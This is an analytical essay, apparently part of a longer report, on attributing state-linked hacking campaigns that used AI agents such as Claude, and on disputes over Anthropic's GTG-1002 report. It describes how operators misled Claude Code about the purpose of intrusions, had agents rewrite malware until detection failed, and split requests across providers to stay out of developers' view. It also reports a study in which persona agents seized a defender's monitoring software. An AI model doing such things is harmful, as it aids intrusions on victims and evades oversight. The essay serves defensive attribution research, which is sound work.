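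When a model works as an agent, it can use tool calls to run programs, search networks and copy data. The log of these calls is better evidence of what happened than the user's description. In 2016 E-ISAC could only infer that the Ukrainian grid attackers had tested their tools beforehand, whereas Anthropic observed GTG-10007 testing exploits on lab copies of security products. But a paid security tester and a thief may run the same commands. One attacker affiliated with the ShinyHunters crime group claimed to have collected legitimate rewards for reporting flaws from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. Public attack frameworks such as PentAGI make it even harder to tell users apart, because unrelated users can produce similar logs.

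**Working hours.** If someone types every instruction by hand, months of timestamps may show when that person sleeps and which holidays they take. This suggests a time zone, but China shares its time zone with other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Timestamps are less useful when AI agents do some of the work. GTG-10007's vulnerability research continued while its operators were away, and the group had 13 agents collecting documents on a schedule. Analysts therefore have to separate what a person typed from what the agents did by themselves.

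**Saved campaign notes.** AI agents often save notes so they can resume work in a later session. GTG-10007's notes included target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions. In a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, the operator's master file named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the work's intended recipients. Such notes may be the closest thing a developer has to written orders, but naming an official as the recipient doesn't prove that the official asked for anything. People also share notes, so matching notes may show only that two users know each other, not that they are the same person. For example, one member of an Iranian opposition network loaded the movement's doctrine into an agent's memory for colleagues to reuse.

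### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

GTG-20006 spied on government ministries, embassies, defence companies and people connected with US foreign policy, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI to build phishing sites, run commands on victims' computers and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

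Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". The US and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Several kinds of evidence support the link, some stronger than others.

One of the operators spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". The language is limited evidence, because Anthropic's report also describes two criminal groups with Russian speakers, one of which included Ukrainian speakers too. The handle would be more useful if it also appeared elsewhere, as "cpyy" did when CrowdStrike traced it to a Chinese army building. Anthropic does not connect "JackPoterz" to a real name or to any earlier operation by Midnight Blizzard.

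The targets are better evidence of a Russian intelligence operation. The group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, and it took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior officials. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. The whole collection would be most useful to a state at war with Ukraine, although criminals might try to sell some of it.

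The targets point less clearly to the SVR in particular. Microsoft (2026) describes Midnight Blizzard's main targets as governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT service providers. The embassies and ministries fit that description, but the drone manufacturers do not. The GRU would also have at least as much use for drone technology as the SVR.

The strongest evidence comes from the methods and tools. On 31 July Microsoft described a campaign it called CaptiveCrunch, which targeted guest Wi-Fi at hotels and other venues. The attackers redirected guests' traffic to their own servers and offered them fake updates that contained malware. Anthropic saw GTG-20006 use the same method after breaking into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and identified this activity as the campaign in Microsoft's report. Microsoft and Anthropic also both saw the attackers trick people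 into entering a code on a genuine Microsoft sign-in page, which gave the attackers access to the victims' accounts.

The names of the tools match too. Anthropic lists a Windows program called CloudSyncSvc. Microsoft found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service", which the attackers controlled from a panel labelled "CloudSync Console". Other hackers could copy any one of these methods, but two separate groups are unlikely to have used them all in the same months with such similar names.

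This shows that Anthropic and Microsoft were probably watching the same people, whom Microsoft calls Storm-2945, but not that those people belong to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft bases that conclusion on similarities to Storm-2372, an earlier part of Midnight Blizzard. The similarities include the sign-in trick, how the attackers copied email, their approaches to victims over messaging apps and their choice of victims. Microsoft notes that other groups use the sign-in trick too.

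The link to the SVR therefore depends on three judgements. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 95 per cent chance that GTG-20006 is Storm-2945, an 80 per cent chance that, if so, Storm-2945 is part of Midnight Blizzard, and a 95 per cent chance that, if both are right, Midnight Blizzard is the SVR. The chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 72 per cent. That is the minimum chance that the SVR is responsible, since it might still be responsible if one of the judgements were wrong. Even very detailed session records can't make the attribution much more certain than the least certain of these judgements.

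An analyst also cannot count the two companies' conclusions as independent confirmations. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation, while Anthropic relied on public reporting for the name Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic's records still provided a check on Microsoft's conclusion, because they could have contradicted it. Microsoft would have had to reconsider if "JackPoterz" had been a Korean speaker, but a Russian speaker could just as easily have worked for the GRU.

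That possibility is plausible because a GRU group, Forest Blizzard, had recently used a similar method. Microsoft (2026) reported in April that the group had been redirecting traffic from home and small-office routers since at least August 2025. Microsoft acknowledged the similarity in July but still attributed the hotel campaign to Storm-2945. According to CPO Magazine, the security company ReliaQuest had linked a similar campaign to the GRU group. As with the Polish attack, Russia's responsibility is clearer than that of any particular Russian service.

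### GTG-10007 and the students in Hunan

Anthropic knew more about the people in GTG-10007 and less about who might have employed them. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing and communications at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic does not explain how it learned this, but the student may have asked its AI model for help preparing for interviews.

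The group targeted about 50 organisations. It copied students' personal data from an education-technology company, entered a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its agents also searched for unknown flaws in security products. They took a product's code apart, hypothesised where it might be vulnerable, wrote an exploit and revised it until it worked in the lab. One of these automated workflows identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

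Anthropic calls this a "sustained espionage operation" but doesn't name a state sponsor. The two students might have worked for a security service or one of its contractors. They might have been collecting exploits to sell, or trying to impress an employer. Their colleagues might also have had a government client the students didn't know about. Similarly, in Lin's example of George, the Chinese hacker in Greece, investigators know who was at the keyboard but not who wanted the attack. If Pavel Frolov was a GRU officer, as the US indictment of Sandworm's officers alleges, the GRU was the likely sponsor, but knowing that someone is an undergraduate doesn't point to a sponsor in the same way.

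Some of the activity looks like work for a government. The group studied the networks of foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Its 13 collection agents downloaded public material from US military and government sites, and another program turned the material into something like intelligence reports and delivered them to a distribution portal. Anthropic says the material matched state intelligence priorities. Because the reports went to a distribution portal, the operator presumably expected somebody else to read them, but Anthropic does not say who had access.

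Other evidence makes foreign espionage less likely. Anthropic says the operators concentrated their hands-on intrusions "exclusively on domestic China victims". A foreign intelligence service would have little obvious reason to hack Chinese companies. This focus is also hard to reconcile with the theft of records from the Southeast Asian agency, unless an automated workflow retrieved them with little human help.

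An example with invented numbers shows how an analyst could combine these clues. Suppose the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a government body directed the group. The intelligence-style reports are three times as likely if it did, the focus on Chinese victims is six times as likely if it did not, and the students' names are equally likely either way. If the clues are independent, the odds become 1/4 × 3 × 1/6, or 1 to 8, a probability of 11 per cent. An analyst who thought that Chinese security services often let contractors practise on domestic companies would give the focus on Chinese victims much less weight. Using a ratio of 1/2 instead of 1/6 for that clue would raise the probability to 27 per cent.

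A contract, a payment record or a message assigning targets could settle whether a state sponsored the group. Anthropic would see such evidence only if an operator uploaded it or mentioned it in a session.

### Wording and confidence

Anthropic gives a confidence level for some of its conclusions but not for others.

| Case | Conclusion | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-20006 | Consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard | None |
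| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, including two students | None |
| GTG-14010, recruitment of Uyghurs in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security, not the agency itself | Low |
| GTG-14022, briefings on dissidents | A contractor with clients in the Chinese government | Medium |
| GTG-14022, briefings on dissidents | Two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor | High |
| GTG-84002, campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Linked to UAE government officials | High |
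| GTG-17001, anti-torpedo weapon | Associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, but no specific entity identified | None |

Developer telemetry is more useful for linking accounts than for identifying who employs the people using them. In GTG-14022, Anthropic was more confident that the accounts belonged together than about who the users worked for. In GTG-14010, its low confidence applies only to whether the operator was a contractor or a state agency. It describes the operation as "government-aligned" without that reservation.

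Anthropic's report describes GTG-20006 with varying degrees of certainty. It puts the case under the heading "Russian espionage" and elsewhere calls the group "a state espionage operator". Both descriptions are firmer than its statement that the evidence is consistent with public reporting. That more careful statement is the best guide to what Anthropic is prepared to defend.

News coverage can remove more of the qualifications. Otto (2026) wrote in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that two Chinese undergraduates "ran" the exploit operation. Anthropic had said only that two of the operators were undergraduates, which leaves open the possibility that they were junior members of a larger team and someone else was in charge.

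Google has an advantage over Anthropic because it also investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines evidence from Google's Gemini models, research, and the work of Mandiant, the incident-response firm Google owns. If Mandiant found an unusual program on a victim's network and Google's records showed a Gemini user writing the same program the month before, Google could connect that user to the break-in without waiting for another company to publish anything.

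Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. Google reports in its tracker that APT27, a "PRC-nexus threat actor", used Gemini to develop software for managing a network of relay devices. The software passed traffic through three devices in turn and supported mobile routers, which suggests that the operators wanted to hide where their attacks came from. Google doesn't explain how it knew that the user was APT27, or how confident it was. "Nexus" is also vague, since it can cover a government agency, a contractor or a group that merely has some connection with the country.

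In the same report, Google did state high confidence that an AI model, though probably not Gemini, had helped to find a previously unknown flaw and write an exploit for it. Google based this conclusion on the exploit's code. The exploit's users were criminals, but OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, attributed it to state-backed groups from North Korea, China and Russia. Google's report does discuss hackers linked to all three countries, but in connection with other activity. Someone who read only the database entry would get the wrong culprit and see no sign of uncertainty.

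OpenAI also publishes reports on misuse. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) contrasts them with Anthropic's, which include in-depth analysis of several campaigns and indicators of compromise that security teams can use. Without indicators, other companies are less able to confirm an attribution or find a mistake in it. OpenAI evidently shares some information privately, as it did with the tip about Kenya and its help to Microsoft.

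### What a developer cannot see

A developer sees only what passes through its own models. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversations, another company's model for suggested replies and a third model for images, so no single provider would have seen the whole fraud. Splitting work this way could also hide a state-linked operation, particularly if the operators send their most revealing requests elsewhere. The developers of the chikungunya platform did nearly this when they used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

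Some customers also have agreements under which the developer does not keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic says the chikungunya platform used a service with such an agreement to hide its content, and that its users kept reaching Claude through partners with similar agreements after the first bans. In those cases, investigators may know that someone used the model but be unable to read what they asked for.

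Even with a complete record of the sessions, a developer can't see what the operator does with the work elsewhere. Anthropic says it loses sight of propaganda campaigns once they go live and relies on public research and other companies' data to find out what happened. Hacking is a partial exception, because an agent that breaks into a network sends the results back to the model. But if Claude only helps write the malware, as it did for one Iranian group that targeted people in Iran, Anthropic may never learn who the victims were.

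Open-weight models are a bigger problem because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, which leaves the developer with no sessions to read and no account to ban. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform used models running on the service's own equipment, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but could not switch off the platform or see what its users did with it. A Chinese researcher who designed software for attacking air defences also connected it to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic learned of both local models only because their operators also used Claude, so an operator who used only local models would not have appeared in its report.

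The published cases are a poor guide to how state hackers use AI. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and Martin notes that the company gives no broader figures for how much misuse it detects. The people Anthropic catches are also likely to be less careful than those it misses. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, as warning that companies will stop sharing such findings if nobody encourages or requires them to.

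If attackers use only open-weight models, investigators have to start with the victims, as they did in Ukraine in 2015, but they may find new kinds of evidence. According to CyberInsider, Google described a 2026 intrusion in which the attacker compromised a victim's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a prepared set of instructions for agents. If an attacker leaves prompts or instructions like these behind, investigators can read some of what the attacker told the model, even though no AI company has a copy.

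## The dispute over Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, of using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing they could check, and the Chinese government made a similar complaint. Anthropic later gave some of its reasons for blaming China, but did not release the records behind them.

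### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the full account. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Over the next ten days its investigators worked out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as they found them. The company confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions and named none of the targets.

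The operators had built software that directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through the stages of an intrusion, and they misled the model about the purpose of the work. A person chose each target. Claude then scanned the network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators had to approve the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes made them up, including passwords that did not work.

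Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Its full report calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving a confidence level. The phrase "high confidence" appears in Anthropic's shorter post of the same title, published the same day.

### The evidence against China

The full 13-page report contains very little evidence that China was responsible. Anthropic describes the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, lists the kinds of organisation it targeted, and mentions signs that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. An intelligence service might do all of this, but so might criminals, who also attack banks and technology companies and sell access to one another. The tools were mostly free software that any security tester can download. Anthropic also warned that less experienced and less well-funded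 groups could now carry out attacks on this scale, which makes the scale weaker evidence of a state's involvement.

Anthropic's report leaves out much of what an AI developer is well placed to see, including what language the operators wrote in, where they connected from, how they paid and when they worked. Anthropic also did not connect GTG-1002 to any group that other companies track.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described some of the evidence shortly afterwards in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared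 to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had further evidence that he could not share.

Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangers of advanced models, gave a similar explanation to the US Congress on 17 December. His written statement is in the hearing record, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He also said that the operators took lunch breaks, and he cited technical evidence from the network they had used to hide the origin of their traffic.

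The working hours suggest that the operators had office jobs, probably in China. The holiday is better evidence of the country than the hours, because other countries in China's time zone don't share all its holidays. Neither Klein nor Graham named the holiday, and it would help to know which one they meant, because China's National Day break starts on 1 October, after the ten days in which Anthropic says it mapped the campaign. The lunch breaks must have been gaps in the operators' own instructions, since Claude could work for hours without new ones. Employees of a private Chinese company would keep the same hours as government staff, and an impostor could copy those hours.

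Without a list of names, outsiders can't judge whether the choice of targets points to China. Thirty organisations that all worked on subjects of interest to Chinese intelligence would be good evidence, but categories such as "technology companies" and "financial institutions" would fit almost any attacker.

The infrastructure could be the best evidence. If GTG-1002 used servers that only one known Chinese group had controlled before, that would be a strong link to that group. The link would be much weaker if GTG-1002 only hid its traffic in a similar way or rented the same relays as several other groups. Graham said the attackers controlled the network, but neither he nor Klein said which earlier group it resembled or how closely.

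An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the missing details. Suppose an analyst is sure that the operators worked in China and puts the odds that the state sponsored them at 1 to 3. The office hours they kept are twice as likely with state sponsorship as without it, and their choice of targets is three times as likely. If those clues are independent, the odds become 1/3 × 2 × 3, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the minimum for Britain's "almost certainly", the analyst needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Anthropic may well have such evidence in its infrastructure records or in what Klein held back. Outsiders have reason to think Chinese state sponsorship likely, but they can't reach high confidence without relying on Anthropic's judgement.

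### What the critics said

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques. Murray (2025) notes in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators, an organisation Anthropic had not contacted could not find out whether it was a victim. Murray adds that US and allied agencies had published detailed indicators with a recent warning about Chinese state hackers.

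This complaint is mostly about defence, since a list of IP addresses would not by itself show that China was responsible. But it also affects the attribution, because Klein's case relied partly on overlapping infrastructure. If Anthropic had published the addresses, other security companies could have compared them with their own records of Chinese groups. CERT Polska relied on published information of this kind to link the Polish attack to Static Tundra.

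A more direct objection is that Anthropic named China without saying why. The Stack quotes a security consultant, "Kostas T", who complained that the company had not given defenders a single indicator "or attribution hint". A New York Times article, republished in The Star as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), also noted that Anthropic had not disclosed in its report how it identified the hackers. Klein and Graham have since partly answered this objection, but they describe the evidence only briefly.

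On 14 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report, criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking, according to The Star. Like Russia's denials over Sandworm, his response is almost useless for working out who was responsible. But Lin was right that the report lacked evidence for its accusation.

Others doubted that Chinese state hackers would use Claude. The Grugq, a security researcher, asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected them to build something in-house, where an American company could not watch them. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington.

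This objection does concern attribution, but it is weak. Chinese hackers had used American models before, and Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that some had used Claude against targets in Vietnam. Graham explained that the attackers probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent. Saade's theory is also hard to reconcile with the attackers' efforts to hide their connections, since someone who wanted Anthropic to identify them as Chinese could have made it much easier.

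The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent drew at least as much criticism as the attribution. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. The article also questioned the value of so much automation when most of the attacks failed. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

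Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use, but did not publish the counts or explain how it had combined them. The percentage also depends on which work is counted. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system to build. The full report's figure covers only "tactical work", whereas the shorter post applies it to the whole campaign. A day after publishing the post, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

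None of this has much bearing on who was behind the attacks. Even if Claude had done only 40 per cent of the work, China would be just as likely to be responsible. The correction concerns a number in a summary and not the evidence against China, though it is a reason to read Anthropic's other claims more carefully.

The last objection was that Anthropic stood to gain. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security specialist Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released models that anyone could download.

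Wanting to promote Claude might lead Anthropic to exaggerate what the model had done, but would not by itself be a reason to blame China. Anthropic's policy goals are more relevant. In the testimony in which he blamed China, Graham cited the attack in urging Congress to keep advanced AI chips out of Chinese hands. This doesn't make the attribution false, and Anthropic also had to admit that spies had used its product for up to two weeks before it noticed. But because Anthropic benefits from naming China, it should expect others to ask for its evidence.

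### Anthropic's reasons for withholding evidence

Anthropic did not explain in the report why it had left out the indicators, but said it had notified the authorities and, where appropriate, the organisations affected. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had also given indicators to technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. According to Graham, the recipients included other leading AI developers.

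This partly answers Murray, because victims known to Anthropic could protect themselves without a public list, but it does not help victims that Anthropic missed. If GTG-1002 did hand its access to other teams, those teams could have continued without Claude, and Anthropic would not have seen what they attacked next.

Anthropic also had reason to protect its detection methods. Graham said that one of its automated systems had raised the alarm and prompted a human investigation. If Anthropic revealed exactly what had triggered the alarm, the next attackers could avoid triggering it. This is a better reason for withholding detection rules than the addresses of the attackers' servers, because once Anthropic had banned their accounts, the attackers could assume that it knew those addresses.

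Privacy and continuing investigations are also plausible reasons for leaving out details, although Anthropic did not cite them in the report. Prompts and tool logs may contain a victim's passwords or stolen records, and a server that looks like the attacker's may belong to another victim. The authorities may also want to watch a server without warning its users. But none of these reasons explains why the report left out the office hours, since Klein described them to a reporter soon after it was published.

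Another argument is that indicators are of limited use when attackers rely on common software, because the hash of a free network scanner would match the copy on every legitimate tester's computer. Beaumont made a similar point in a post quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), saying that existing detections should work and that the operational impact was likely zero. If so, defenders lost less from the missing indicators than his other comments imply.

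But GTG-1002 also wrote its own framework to connect Claude to the tools, and it used dedicated servers to run commands and receive signals confirming that an exploit had worked. The addresses of those servers would have been much more distinctive than the scanner's hash. A victim could have searched its logs for connections to them, at least for the period when GTG-1002 was using them.

### Changes in wording

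MITRE's catalogue of attacks has an entry for the campaign, with more cautious wording than Anthropic used in 2025.

| Source | Description of GTG-1002 | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, full report, November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | None |
| Anthropic, shorter post, November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | High |
| Graham's written statement, December 2025 | Group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party | High |
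| Anthropic, September 2026 | "Suspected state-sponsored campaign", with no country named | None |
| MITRE | "Likely China nexus espionage actor" | "Likely" |

"Nexus" is as vague here as in Google's description of APT27, so MITRE leaves open who employed the hackers. That is a sensible reading of the public evidence, but it doesn't independently corroborate Anthropic's attribution, because MITRE's description of the campaign comes almost entirely from Anthropic's report. The House committee that invited Graham to testify had also taken the attribution from Anthropic, as its letters show in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025).

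Anthropic's change of wording in 2026 may not mean it had become less sure. The new wording appears in a passing reference to the earlier case, and the company uses "suspected state-sponsored" for other groups in the same report. Still, readers of only the later report would not learn that Anthropic had blamed China with high confidence.

### What the 2026 report repaired

In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for five of the groups in its new report, including the Russian spies it calls GTG-20006 and criminals linked to ShinyHunters. The indicators varied by group and included IP addresses, domains and Telegram group identifiers. Defenders could search for these traces, and other security companies could check whether the same servers had appeared in attacks they had investigated. This largely addressed the complaint that Anthropic's reports contained nothing defenders could use.

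Anthropic still published no indicators for GTG-1002, so the gap in its report on that group remained. It also published none for GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two students in Hunan. By then GTG-1002's servers had probably been out of use for months, so publishing their addresses would have had fewer drawbacks for Anthropic than in 2025. Anthropic may have been protecting a continuing investigation, but it did not say so.

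The newer report also weakens part of the older one. Anthropic now says an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI has given individuals abilities that used to require a well-funded team. GTG-1002's skill and coordination were among the few details in the 2025 report that seemed to point to a state. Without them, the case against China depends even more on the operation's infrastructure and targets, which Anthropic has described only in general terms.

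### Why iSIGHT was easier to check

iSIGHT also relied on undisclosed sources when it blamed Sandworm for the Ukrainian blackout in January 2016. But it explained the main steps of its reasoning, and other companies had copies of the malware and could test each step without iSIGHT's permission or access to its sources.

The GTG-1002 case had no equivalent of the KillDisk sample. The scanners and password crackers were publicly available, so their use did not identify the attackers, and Anthropic held the session records. A victim could examine its own logs, but these might show only an ordinary-looking intrusion with no sign of Claude's involvement, and they would cover just one of about 30 targets.

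iSIGHT named a group it had been tracking for years and said it did not know whether the hackers were freelance. Anthropic named a state sponsor but no previously known group, a more ambitious claim that it supported with less public evidence.

Security companies can still publish checkable evidence about hackers who use AI. In October 2025, a month before Anthropic's report, the US company Volexity described a suspected Chinese group, UTA0388, and included indicators and details of the group's methods, according to The Stack. Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models, but had to infer this from signs such as the group's pace and nonsensical decisions. Anthropic could see the AI use directly but had to infer who was behind it. If both companies had evidence from the same operation, each could check the other's weaker conclusion.

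A security company with good records of Chinese hacking groups could test Klein's claim about GTG-1002's infrastructure from the server addresses, without seeing any prompts. Some of the companies that received Anthropic's indicators may already have done this. If one of them publicly named the earlier group that the servers matched and said how close the match was, that would support the attribution more than another statement from Anthropic would.

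## How AI changes an attacker's technical fingerprints

A company that finds intruders on its network usually cannot see their prompts, even if an AI model did most of the work. It has to rely on the same kinds of clues that investigators used in Ukraine: the attackers' malware, habits, skill, pace and language. Those clues used to come from people, but if a model writes the code and carries out the attack, some of them come from the model, which many other attackers may also be using.

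### Malware that a model can rewrite

In 2018 ESET linked two backdoors to one group because unrelated programmers were unlikely to have written such similar code. AI weakens this argument in two ways. A group can have a model rewrite its malware repeatedly, so two of its programs may have little code in common. And unrelated programmers who ask the same model for the same kind of backdoor may get similar code.

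Suppose an analyst used to find a close match between two programs in 60 per cent of cases where the same group had written both, and in 1 per cent of cases where different groups had. The likelihood ratio was 60. If rewriting code with AI cuts the first figure to 20 per cent, and different groups' use of the same models raises the second to 5 per cent, the ratio falls to 4. Both changes are guesses, but either one alone would make a match weaker evidence that one group wrote both programs.

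*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The users of 560 accounts had developed malware with AI, and about 65 per cent had used it to disguise files or code. The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so these shares may not hold for attackers in general.

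File hashes are less useful against a group such as GTG-20006, whose agents rebuilt its malware after each detection. Such a hash may stop being useful sooner than the IP address of a rented server. Other traces are harder to change. A rebuilt program still has to contact the attackers' server and send data in a format the server accepts, so the attackers can't change the format without also changing the server. GTG-20006 also kept a tool name long enough for both Anthropic and Microsoft to see it.

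### Whose habits are they?

An agentic offensive framework is software that directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), these frameworks change the speed and scale of attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures, but not the techniques themselves. Defenders can therefore keep using the same protections, but identifying the attacker may be harder because the software now chooses many of the techniques. Two unrelated groups using the same framework may scan a network in the same order, and one group that changes frameworks may suddenly seem to change its habits.

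Analysts usually record attackers' habits using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which numbers each technique. Guru and her co-authors fitted all 13,873 actions they observed into it, but they point out that it has no entry for an agent that runs several stages by itself or decides where to go next. A person typing commands and an agent working alone can therefore end up with identical lists of techniques. The way a group sets up and instructs its agents may be a recognisable habit, but analysts have nowhere to record it in the catalogue.

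### Five groups played by one model

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could imitate known advanced persistent threats (APTs), the security industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed groups. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to act as Sandworm, the GRU group APT28, the Russian group APT29 (another name for Midnight Blizzard), the Chinese group APT41 or North Korea's Lazarus Group. For each group, they wrote a long prompt based on its page in MITRE's catalogue, including the group's aims, methods and example commands. The Sandworm prompt attributed the Ukrainian blackouts to the group.

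Each persona attacked each of two practice networks twice, once against each of two AI defenders, for a total of 20 runs. The first network imitated a technology company, with about 20 machines and few internal barriers. The second, labeled "military" in the study, imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines behind separate firewalls. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

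The attackers broke into the company network in all ten runs and took full control of between two and 12 machines. On the military network, they took over no machines in nine of the ten runs. In the other, a Sandworm run, the attacker captured two machines after the defender's session had ended.

All five personas started in much the same way, by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, they also took over Velociraptor, the defender's monitoring software, and used it to send commands to other machines. That technique appears in none of the five groups' profiles.

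The researchers then listed the techniques each persona had used on the company network and calculated the share that appeared in the real group's MITRE profile, which they call precision.

| Persona | Techniques observed | Of these, in the group's profile | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
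| Lazarus Group | 38 | 21 | 55% |

They concluded that investigators could plausibly mistake the imitations for the real groups, and that anyone with a suitable model could now stage a false-flag operation.

### What the precision scores measure

The scores don't support that conclusion, because the researchers built each persona from the same MITRE page they later used to score it. A high score mainly shows that Opus 4.6 followed its instructions.

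Precision also takes no account of what the model left out. Across the 20 runs, the personas used between 4 and 34 per cent of the relevant techniques in their groups' profiles. None of them got in through a phishing email or used custom malware. The Sandworm persona did not destroy data or wipe a disk, although the real group is best known for doing so. The runs therefore left nothing comparable to BlackEnergy or KillDisk, the tools that led iSIGHT to the real group. (The practice networks had no industrial equipment, so the persona could not have attacked a power grid.)

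The scores would have been easier to interpret if the paper had also tested an agent with no persona and scored each run against the other four groups. If an ordinary hacking agent also scored 60 per cent against Sandworm's profile, the persona would have added nothing. The paper's appendix allows a rough version of the second comparison, because about three-quarters of the techniques it records for the Sandworm persona are also on its list for APT29, a group from a different Russian intelligence service.

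Even behaviour that the researchers describe as typical of one persona turned up in others. They associate APT28 with using stolen password hashes to log in, but the Sandworm, APT41 and Lazarus personas also did this. They associate APT29 with DCSync, a way of copying passwords from a network's central server, but the Sandworm persona also used it.

### Nobody tried to tell them apart

Balassone and colleagues write that defenders could not have distinguished the personas by their early steps, but they do not report a blind test. A language model drafted the account of each run and listed the techniques, and a human supervisor checked its work against the logs. The researchers do not say that the supervisor was unaware which persona had produced each log.

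The researchers could easily run a blind test by removing the labels from the ten company-network logs and asking experienced analysts to name the persona behind each. Analysts who guessed would get about two right. If they got eight right, the model would have reproduced some of the groups' habits. A better test would include logs from human testers imitating the same groups, since people attacking that network might also start with a scan and find Velociraptor's default password.

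The paper also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. In the abstract, the researchers say that the imitations are good enough to pass for the real groups. In the discussion, they say that the attacks "bear little resemblance" to the assigned profiles and that the imitation is "too generic" to identify anyone. The second claim fits the evidence better. If it is right, investigators of such an attack are more likely to find no suspect than to name the wrong one, unless they match lists of techniques mechanically. Adamov and Carlsson's classifiers worked in a similar way on WhisperGate, and most of them chose Sandworm.

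It is uncertain how far the lack of distinctive behaviour extends to other models, because, as the researchers acknowledge, every attacker in the main experiment used the same model, framework and tools. Their preliminary check with a second framework gave similar precision for APT28 and APT29, but two of the researchers come from the group that developed that framework.

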